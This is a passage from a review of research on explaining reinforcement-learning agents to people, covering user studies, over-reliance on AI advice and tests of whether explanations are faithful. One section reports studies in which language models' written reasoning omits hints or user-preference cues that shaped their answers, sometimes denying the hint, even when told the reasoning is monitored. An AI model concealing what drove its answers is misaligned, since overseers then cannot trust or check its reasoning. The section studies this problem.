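In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested how well 124 people with no training in AI could describe an agent and predict its actions. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly had to attack one of the objects on a map, such as a fort or a tank. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group received no explanations, and the others saw saliency maps, reward bars or both after each decision.

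A *saliency map* is a picture of what the agent attends to. The researchers' program changed one property of an object, such as its health, and measured how much the agent's Q-value changed. The more the Q-value changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

*Reward bars* split a Q-value into the different kinds of reward that it consists of. Take the dosing agent's patient with healthy kidneys, high pressure and a week of treatment left. If the agent expects no dangerous drops in pressure after tomorrow, the bars have these values:

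| Dose | Points for pressure in range | Penalty for pressure too low | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| High | 5.2 | −2.0 | 3.2 |

A doctor can see from the bars that the high dose ranks last because of the penalty, which she could not tell from the Q-value alone.

At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither. What participants noticed also varied with the kind of explanation they had seen. All eight who noticed that the agent gave far too much weight to avoiding harm to its friends had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

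But it remained unclear whether the explanations improved people's predictions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations guessed wrong after trying to take account of the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and how healthy each enemy was.

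Reward bars did seem to help people predict one of the agent's odder behaviours. Many people expected it to attack an enemy tank that threatened a friendly city, but it attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen reward bars.

The explanations also took effort to use. People who saw reward bars reported a higher mental load than those who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report of the same experiment, says that people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Many people with reward bars predicted the agent's action by imagining what the next set of bars would look like. Those who had only the bars referred to the current state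 of the game less often than any other group. In a car, it would be dangerous for a driver to study the display instead of the road.

### The choice of situations mattered more than saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined saliency maps with policy summaries in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman. One had the game's normal reward function, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched five short clips of each agent. Some saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and others saw random clips. About half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video.

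People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent, and they were more satisfied. The saliency maps made no significant difference, though there were signs that they helped people describe an agent's strategy in words, but only when combined with well-chosen clips.

One participant did not know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around more of the board or one that focused on a small area. Saliency maps of agents are hard to interpret because, like the heat maps on chest X-rays, they show what influenced a decision but not how.

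Participants also chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, a choice Huber and colleagues treat as a measure of appropriate trust. Without saliency maps, people chose better after watching HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than after watching random ones. Like the original Pacman experiments, this task shows little about whether people could supervise an agent.

### Confidence and accuracy

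Researchers can test whether people understand an agent by asking them to identify its goal, as well as by asking them to predict its next move. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. The researchers trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a situation from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

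| Explanation | Correct (25% by chance) | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing for all four goals only when they saw the video. With the forecast of rewards, 50.5% of answers were correct for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but only about 30% on average for the other three. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people only had to notice the minus sign. With descriptions of the next action, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" more often than any other answer, so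 some of these correct answers were probably luck.

People were poor judges of how much they had understood. With descriptions of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were right. They also rated these descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the forecasts of rewards lowest, but their answers were second most accurate with them.

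Some participants said the explanations or the survey itself had confused them, and the researchers did not check whether people were paying attention after the introductory questions. Better instructions might have raised the scores. Even so, the most successful explanation only showed the agent's behaviour and gave no reasons for it.

The user studies in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* also compared what people liked with what helped them. In the first, 20 people answered questions about a group of robots, such as which robot would do a task and whether one task had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with a summary of the robots' joint plans and 3.1 with a separate chart for each robot. The researchers told them their scores before asking for ratings, but they rated the joint summary significantly higher only for completeness.

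In the second study, 21 people answered questions using written explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't, or what they do next. A new method that distinguished between what must happen and what may happen led to more correct answers than an older one, and people rated it higher on all seven measures. The older method left out anything uncertain, so some participants may have lacked information they needed to answer. Both studies compared one kind of explanation with another, so they don't show how well people would have done without any explanation.

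Most recently, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested whether people could use a *decision tree*, a set of yes-or-no rules that a program had fitted to the behaviour of a Ms. Pacman agent. In four situations, 50 participants received the tree and some numbers describing the state, and worked out which action the tree would choose. They could get every answer right by comparing these numbers, which had no clear meaning in the game, with the tree's thresholds, without learning anything about how the agent plays. The study had no comparison group, and it scored answers against the tree's choices, not the agent's. It tests whether people can follow written rules, which matters to an auditor, but a driver or nurse has to anticipate an agent without working through a diagram.

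### When an explanation helps novices and slows experts

In the studies so far, participants only watched the agent or answered questions about it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had each participant work with an agent, a simulated robot, to build a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts. The person could also gather materials, and had to do all the building.

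In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. They saw no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or a decision tree of its whole policy with the current branch highlighted. Both explanations helped people understand the robot's current decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

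In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 other people as they built the house with each version of the robot. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not help them. Experts were slower with explanations. They were also slower when the screen showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own policy.

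The tree was best for prediction in the first experiment but did not speed up either group in the second. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading it took time and attention away from building. The experts may also have had little to learn, since the robot was designed to be cooperative and probably did roughly what they expected.

Even so, participants gave the robot with the tree the best ratings. The researchers had told them they were working with three different robots, but all three ran the same program. Participants still thought the one that showed its tree was more intelligent than the one that explained nothing.

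The experiment was small, and the researchers split the group only after seeing two clusters in the building times. But the result fits the findings on car displays, where drivers who saw two kinds of information at once may have had too much to look at. A surgeon working with a robot would probably do better to study its policy before an operation than to read about it during one.

### How explanations can cause over-reliance

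An explanation can make an AI's bad advice more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone would nearly always have done better than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. On such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if they learn nothing about when the AI is wrong.

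An invented example shows how much this matters. An AI gives yes-or-no answers, and people accept or reject each one. Adding an explanation makes them accept 90% of its right answers instead of 85%, and 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. The effect on 100 decisions depends on how accurate the AI is:

| AI's accuracy | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted | Net change in correct decisions |
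|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 | 1 | +3.75 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 |

The same explanation looks helpful, useless or harmful, although people have become worse at telling good advice from bad in all three cases.

To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer to a logic question.

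People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. However, explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing only the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In a pilot study, people followed wrong advice less readily when the highlighting also showed evidence for the opposite answer. The researchers then designed explanations that argued for the alternative only when the AI was unsure. These explanations did not significantly improve results either, though there were signs that they moved people's reliance in the right direction. Doctors showed a similar weakness in the antidepressant experiment, where simple explanations made wrong recommendations more harmful.

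### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more capable than the AI, and worse when they were less capable. One possible reason is that people who know a task well can tell which advice to use, while those who know it less well overrule advice they should have taken.

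Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Their analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This shortfall remains with more capable AI, though both analyses are too uncertain to conclude that it has grown.

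In the most recent evidence, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger improvements over people alone. This suggests that explanations help, but the analysis is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Explanations could also have produced this pattern by merely persuading people to follow an AI that was better than they were, as in the first row of the invented example.

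Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work, though this too is only a correlation. It is still encouraging for a clinic like the one in the earlier example, which leaves patients with weak kidneys to a doctor, because nobody there has to read an explanation of every dose.

These averages don't show whether a hospital should let an agent work alone. The experiments measured different things, including speed, accuracy and creative quality, and averaging them reveals little about rare disasters. A doctor who slows the agent down and sometimes overrules it wrongly may still be worth having if she prevents one fatal dose. The averages also don't separate chatbots that help with a task from language-model agents that carry out a long series of actions. People may like a summary of what such an agent does without learning more from it. In the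 SySLLM study, people preferred the written summaries but were no better at recognising the agent.

### Were the experiments a fair test?

Most of these tasks were artificial, so the results may understate how much explanations help. People have little reason to care about a Pacman agent's goals, and they know less about it than a doctor knows about drugs. The 2026 meta-analysis gives this objection some support because online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, although that result concerns AI assistance in general rather than explanations. The closest test with professionals is Nagendran's experiment with intensive care doctors, in which suggestions with explanations had no more effect than suggestions alone. The cases were still simulated, so doctors might behave differently when a real patient's life is at stake.

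Lack of effort can't explain all the disappointing results. Participants in the goal-identification study may well have had no reason to read the explanations carefully, since everyone was paid the same £5. But Huber's participants had to pass a quiz about saliency maps and earned a bonus for each correct answer, and the maps still brought no significant benefit. Anderson's participants also used their explanations, and those who had both kinds spent so long on them that they ran out of time. Neither experiment varied the reward for reading, so neither shows how much motivation matters.

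The best-supported objection is that many explanations did not tell people what they needed to know. When researchers gave people different kinds of information about the same agent, the results often differed greatly. A video of what the agent does in similar situations helped people identify its goal, but a picture of what it was looking at did not. A summary of how robots work as a group helped people answer questions about the group more than separate accounts of each robot did. Bansal and colleagues note that they tested only explanations of single recommendations. Their results are a reason not to attach an argument to every recommendation, but they do not show what would happen if people learned beforehand where the AI tends to fail.

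## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the agent?

Warning people where an agent fails will help them only if the warning is true. The *faithfulness* of an explanation is the degree to which it is true of the agent. Users can't judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation sounds, because a false one may sound just as good.

Claims about what an agent does are easier to check than claims about why it does it. Anyone with enough records can check the claim that a dosing agent never gives a high dose to a patient with weak kidneys. Records alone can't show whether the agent avoids high doses because they might make the patient faint, since an agent that merely copied doctors' past prescriptions might give the same doses.

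### Real clips that give a false picture

A summary made of real clips can still mislead because, as Admoni and colleagues complain, it limits viewers to "cherry-picked" scenarios.

Suppose the dosing agent has made 1,000 decisions. Of these, 940 were routine and correct, and 50 were emergencies that it handled well. In the other 10, it gave a dangerously high dose to a patient who was taking a second drug. The agent never learned that this combination is dangerous, so its Q-values rate these 10 decisions as unimportant. Someone now picks five clips:

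| How they choose | What the clips most likely show | What a viewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Highest importance scores | Five emergencies, handled well | Emergencies are common and the agent never fails |
| At random | Five routine decisions | The work is uneventful and the agent never fails |
| Known failures only | Five dangerous doses | The agent is useless |

A note that emergencies make up 5% of decisions would correct part of the first viewer's mistake, but she still wouldn't know about the dangerous doses. Random checks, like the monthly samples planned in Utah, could easily miss those doses too. Somebody has to look for failures deliberately, for example by testing each group of patients separately, and then tell viewers how common the failures are.

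Written explanations can leave out rare cases too, as in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. The researchers kept only the most frequent 70% of the records, because the explanations then matched the agent's behaviour best. These explanations scored 54 out of 100 on the main measure of this match, compared with 43 when every record was included. The researchers concluded that the rare cases were probably outliers. An overall score can therefore improve when an explanation omits rare patients a doctor needs to know about.

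### When something simpler stands in for the policy

Many explanations replace the agent's policy with a simpler rule. For the dosing agent, such a rule might assign a high dose to patients with very high blood pressure, a medium dose to those with high blood pressure, and a low dose to everyone else. This rule ignores kidney function, so it predicts the wrong dose for patients with weak kidneys whose blood pressure is high or very high. If these patients account for 5% of decisions, the rule matches the agent 95% of the time. But a doctor who learned the rule would expect too large a dose for these patients and might override the agent's safer choice.

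People can also treat a picture, such as a saliency map, as a substitute for the policy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three came with any further experimental evidence. They then tested three such explanations by changing the game and checking whether the map and the agent responded as each explanation implied.

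The first story came from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should have stayed bright around the tunnel wherever it was. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the map became fainter around tunnels on the left and brighter around those on the right, so the brightness depended heavily on location.

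In Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, the map often highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The agent might have been using the score to keep track of where to go next. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the points the agent earned, usually because it died sooner, so the display did affect its play. But some changes reduced its points far more than others, while the map looked much the same each time, so nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the map.

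The third explanation was the researchers' own impression, from watching, that the agent paid more attention to enemies as they came closer. But their measurements showed no consistent link between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues trained only one kind of agent, so their results don't show that every explanation based on a saliency map is false. The maps may also have correctly identified the pixels that influenced the agent's output, even though people drew the wrong conclusions from them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them.

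### Reasons that a language model writes

SySLLM's precision scores can't show whether the reasons it inferred for an agent's behaviour were right, because the experts who judged its summaries had also only watched the agent.

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This reasoning can mislead, although it looks like better evidence because it comes from the same system as the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models questions with hints that pointed towards a particular answer. The models often followed the hint but did not mention it in their reasoning. Such hints could shift answers by up to 36%, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

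*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises similar results from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had affected their answer.

In these tests, the hint was usually in the user's message. An agent may also pick up information from emails, files or databases while it works. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent open-weight models in both situations. Each of 5,000 test cases included information about the user's preference, such as a political leaning. This information was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material,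 such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. When an answer took the preferred side, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool instead of a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

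The exact rates are uncertain. Another language model judged the reasoning, and a second judge found more recorded decisions, though the overall pattern was the same. Answers took the preferred side only 43–58% of the time. Since there were only two sides, some of those answers may have matched by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record.

A more basic problem with tests based on hints is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. If a doctor says she chose a drug because of the patient's kidneys but doesn't mention that a colleague suggested it, her account is incomplete but may still be true. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't reach the answer without it.

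Omissions in an agent's stated reasoning matter to the person supervising it. If a prescribing agent looked up a patient's records and its reasoning left out a note that had influenced the dose, a doctor who read the reasoning would not know to check the note.

### Driving models that give a reason for each manoeuvre

Some experimental driving systems write a reason before they plan the car's path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation, then plans the next six seconds of driving. For example, it might write that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. NVIDIA tested the model in a car on city streets.

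The model first learned by imitating examples of driving paired with written reasons, but its reasons and planned paths sometimes contradicted each other. NVIDIA then added rewards to the training. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. A separate program translated the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the actions described in the text. The driving model earned a point only if both speed and steering matched.

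| Training of a small version of the model | Grade for reasoning | Agreement between reason and path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Plus a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Plus rewards for good reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

In the second row, the reasoning received much better grades, but the planned path matched it less often, so people who judge explanations by reading them can be misled.

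Even perfect agreement between the stated reason and the planned path would not prove that the reason produced the path. A model could recognise a red light, write "stop for the red light", and plan the stop from the images without using the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore call agreement necessary but not sufficient. They had an annotator compare 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after training with rewards. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

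Researchers can test whether the text affects the path by changing only the text. Nguyen and colleagues did this with ORION, a model whose stated intentions agreed with its driving more often than those of the two Alpamayo models they tested. They took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at other moments on an empty simulated road. This shortened the path ORION planned, but apparently not because of what the text meant. The distance planned for the next three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres with the original text, 0.43 metres with its words shuffled into nonsense, and 0.85 metres with only the word "depicts" repeated.

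*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another model, AutoVLA. On one set of scenes, the model's path matched the direction given in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 cases. But inserting a decision from a different scene changed the path barely more than rewording the original text did. Deleting the text changed the path much more.

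The evidence on Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, is mixed:

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Inserted a text about a car in the way on an empty simulated road | The car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds |
| Manalu and colleagues | Rewrote the stated decision in recorded real-world scenes | The path changed 19% as much as when they blanked the cameras |
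| Manalu and colleagues | Compared the stated direction, left or right, with the planned path | They matched in 71 of 155 scenes |

In a fourth test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave the model contradictory reasons in one scene, and its path did not change.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The simulator was unfamiliar to a model trained on real roads, which may have made it depend more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effect as an upper limit. The road was also empty, so nothing on it contradicted the inserted text. Chembu and colleagues tested a single scene, so their result shows only that the text does not always matter. Manalu and colleagues' scenes are the closest to normal driving, and 19% is not a trivial effect for one rewritten sentence, given how drastic it is to blank the cameras.

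The left-or-right test may be too strict because it is based on where the path ends, and a car that moves around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may end up on either side. But when objects were erased from the images, the model's reasoning consistently stopped mentioning them. In one scene, the stated plan changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same. This mismatch would be dangerous for a driver supervising the car, who might prepare for the manoeuvre in the text and be surprised by the real one.

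The text can therefore influence Alpamayo-1.5's driving, particularly its braking, but nobody has shown that the reason it gives for a particular manoeuvre is the real one. Accurate driving does not show this either. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a model planned paths and how well it answered questions about causes in the scene.

### Predicting new cases

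The prediction tests that measure a user's mental model can also check an explanation, as long as the test situations weren't used to make it. A second group should make predictions without the explanation. Otherwise, a doctor who predicts correctly from her own medical knowledge will make a useless explanation look good.

This check can miss rare failures for the same reason that random clips do. A false explanation can also pass it by happening to give the right predictions. Suppose an agent lowers doses for patients with weak kidneys, almost all of whom are old. The explanation "the agent gives old people lower doses" will predict most doses correctly, but it will mislead a doctor treating a young patient with weak kidneys.

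### Changing the stated cause

An explanation can also be tested by changing the cause it names and checking whether the action changes. Suppose the dosing agent gives a low dose to a patient with high blood pressure and gives her weak kidneys as the reason. When a tester changes only her kidney function to healthy, the agent gives a medium dose, so the explanation passes. The same explanation would fail for a patient whose blood pressure is in range, because the agent gives her a low dose whatever the state of her kidneys.

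A true reason can also fail this test. If a car stops for both a red light and a pedestrian, it will still stop when a tester removes only the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian alone would have made it stop. To find this out, the tester would also have to remove the light while leaving the pedestrian in place.

The altered case may also be unrealistic. Atrey and colleagues point out that many saliency maps are made by blurring or covering part of the screen, which produces images the game would never show. Erasing a truck from a photograph may leave its shadow behind, so Manalu and colleagues chose an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections, then inspected the results.

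Tests that edit the text need a different safeguard, because a model may react to any change in wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Nguyen and colleagues reinserted the model's original text through the same process and confirmed that the planned path did not change.

### Running the explanation in the agent's place

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* turns its explanations into rules and tests them on four tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the rules completed the task in some runs. They did badly at balancing a pole on a moving cart and at landing a spacecraft, which the paper attributes partly to wrong actions in a few critical states.

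The pole task shows that a high overall match can be misleading. Averaged over several settings, the rules chose the same action as the agent in 73% of recorded states but earned only 17% of the highest score. A few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole, even if the rest match the agent's.

Rules can also perform well without being true of the agent. In the fourth task, adjusting the tilt of mobile phone antennas, the agent's total reward was 11.08. One set of rules matched its actions 80% of the time and received 10.10, while another matched them only 70% of the time but received 10.88. The first set is therefore a better guide to what the agent will do, although the second would be a better readable replacement for it.

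For a prescribing agent, this check would need a simulator, because nobody should try out approximate rules on patients. The results would be only as good as the simulated patients.

A hospital can do some of this testing itself, without access to the agent's inner workings. It could submit pairs of invented patients who differ only in the reading the agent cites as its reason, and see whether the dose changes. It should include unusual combinations found among its own patients, and repeat the test after every software update.

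## What must an explanation convey?

An explanation can be true of an agent and still be no use to the person who receives it. Suppose the dosing agent gives a low dose to a patient with high blood pressure and weak kidneys, and the doctor asks for an explanation. She could receive at least six kinds of answer, each useful for a different decision:

| What the explanation conveys | What the doctor might learn | Decision it helps with |
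|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | It gives low doses for high pressure when the kidneys are weak | Whether to let it treat such patients |
| What it aims at | It loses ten points if the pressure drops too low | Whether its priorities suit her ward |
| Why it chose this over an alternative | Weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, so a medium dose would act like a larger one | Whether to overrule this dose |
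| What it expects to follow | The pressure will probably stay high for a few days | What to watch for afterwards |
| Where it fails | It has no record of other drugs the patient takes | Which patients to treat herself |
| How sure it is | About 2 in 100 doses for patients like this one are unsafe | Whether to check this dose |

Researchers have built methods for giving all of these answers but have not settled which answers users need. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found that researchers don't even agree on how to classify the methods.

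### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that AI researchers should learn from how people explain things to each other. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) summarises his view that explanations are contrastive (why this rather than that?), selective (which of the many causes matter here?) and social (what does this listener need?).

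Merhout and Inclezan (2026) argue in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* that explanations must be contrastive. Every "why" question implies a "rather than", so the answer has to explain why this happened instead of the alternative the person had in mind. If the doctor wonders why her patient got a low dose rather than a medium one, she needs to be told about the patient's kidneys, whereas if she wonders why the agent didn't stop the drug, she needs to be told that it can't. The agent's action is the same in both cases, but neither answer would help someone who had asked the other question.

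Merhout and Inclezan built a program that answers such questions about a nurses' rota. When a manager asks why Zelda has a particular Saturday off, the program forbids that day off, makes a new rota and lists the rules that the new rota has to break. In this case, the new rota would break the rule that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday. Nine of the 12 people who read this explanation said that it made sense straight away.

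Miller's argument is about how people explain things to each other. Whether the same kind of explanation helps people understand an AI agent is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Describing what the agent does

A policy summary describes an agent's behaviour from scratch. An explanation could instead describe how the behaviour differs from something the user already knows, which might be shorter. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this idea with agents that move through a maze.

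Participants first memorised the rule followed by a character called Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, moves down otherwise, and stays put if the way is blocked. They then used decision trees describing other agents to predict each agent's next move. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from Alice and marked the remaining branches as the same as hers.

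Of the 87 participants, 36 failed the practice questions. The other 51 answered significantly faster with the complete tree both when the two trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. They also found small complete trees easier. Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they had about half as many branches, perhaps because people also had to remember Alice's rule.

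This is evidence that a contrast doesn't always help, but it doesn't refute Miller. The trees contained no reasons, and participants had learned Alice's rule only minutes earlier. A nurse who has worked with one version of the dosing agent for a year may find it much easier to learn that the new version differs only for patients with weak kidneys.

### Showing what the agent aims at

The reward bars in Anderson's experiment came from *reward decomposition*, in which developers train the agent to estimate a separate Q-value for each part of the reward function, such as speed or safety. The agent adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

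Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a) + Q_lane(s, a)

In an invented example, a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway:

| Action | Speed | Safety | Keeping right | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 4 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Overtake | 9 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

The car overtakes because the expected gain of 5 points for speed outweighs the expected losses of 2 for safety and 2 for leaving the right-hand lane. If the developers doubled the weight on safety and changed nothing else, staying behind would score one point higher than overtaking. Knowing this helps someone choose between two cars or decide whether a car's priorities are acceptable.

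In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether such bars help people recognise an agent's priorities. They trained agents with different rewards to drive on a simulated motorway and to play Ms. Pacman. After exclusions, 127 people judged the driving agents and 159 the Pacman agents, saying which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as speeding up or changing lanes. Each participant saw either states selected by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly chosen states, with or without reward bars.

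The bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks, whereas HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Using both was not significantly better overall than using the bars alone, but the combination seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People given both were right about this agent 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars with random states and 18–26% for those who saw no bars.

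The task favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because participants had to rank the rewards that the bars displayed. Asking them to predict the car's next move might have produced a different result, as a prediction task did in Anderson's experiment.

Unlike a saliency map, the bars show the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice. But these numbers are only expectations, so if the car has never learned that ambulances matter, its safety bar will look normal even while the car is blocking one.

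### Explaining why it chose one action over another

A doctor deciding whether to overrule a dose wants to know what made the agent prefer it to hers. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answer such questions with a model of causes and effects. They demonstrated it on an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II:

1. The developers draw a graph of what affects what. In the game, supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys.
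2. While the agent trains, a program uses its experiences to estimate how strongly each action affects each part of the graph.
3. When a user asks why the agent did something, the program follows the graph from that action to the agent's goal. If the chain is long, it reports only the beginning and the end.
4. When a user asks why the agent did *not* do something else, the program follows the chain for both actions and reports where they differ.

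For example, a user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot, and the model estimated that three would be best. The program therefore answers that more depots would help the agent reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups. All four groups watched clips of the agent, and three could also ask for explanations. Participants then predicted what the agent would do in eight other clips. They scored 2 points for a right answer and 1 for "I don't know", so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8.

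| Explanation | Average score, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.2 |
| Names only the variable that the action affects | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

The simpler causal explanation led to significantly better predictions than either no explanation or the one that only named a variable, but the detailed version did not. None of the explanations significantly changed how much people trusted the agent.

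These results are among the better evidence that reasons can help people predict an agent, but the method has two weaknesses for high-stakes use. First, someone has to supply the graph, and a patient is harder to model than a game. Doctors disagree about the right balance of treatments for sepsis, so they might also disagree about the graph. Second, the graph describes how actions affect the game, not how the agent's neural network arrived at its choice. An agent that had only copied good players, without ever pursuing the goal, would get the same explanation. In tests, the causal model still predicted what agents did about 95% of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

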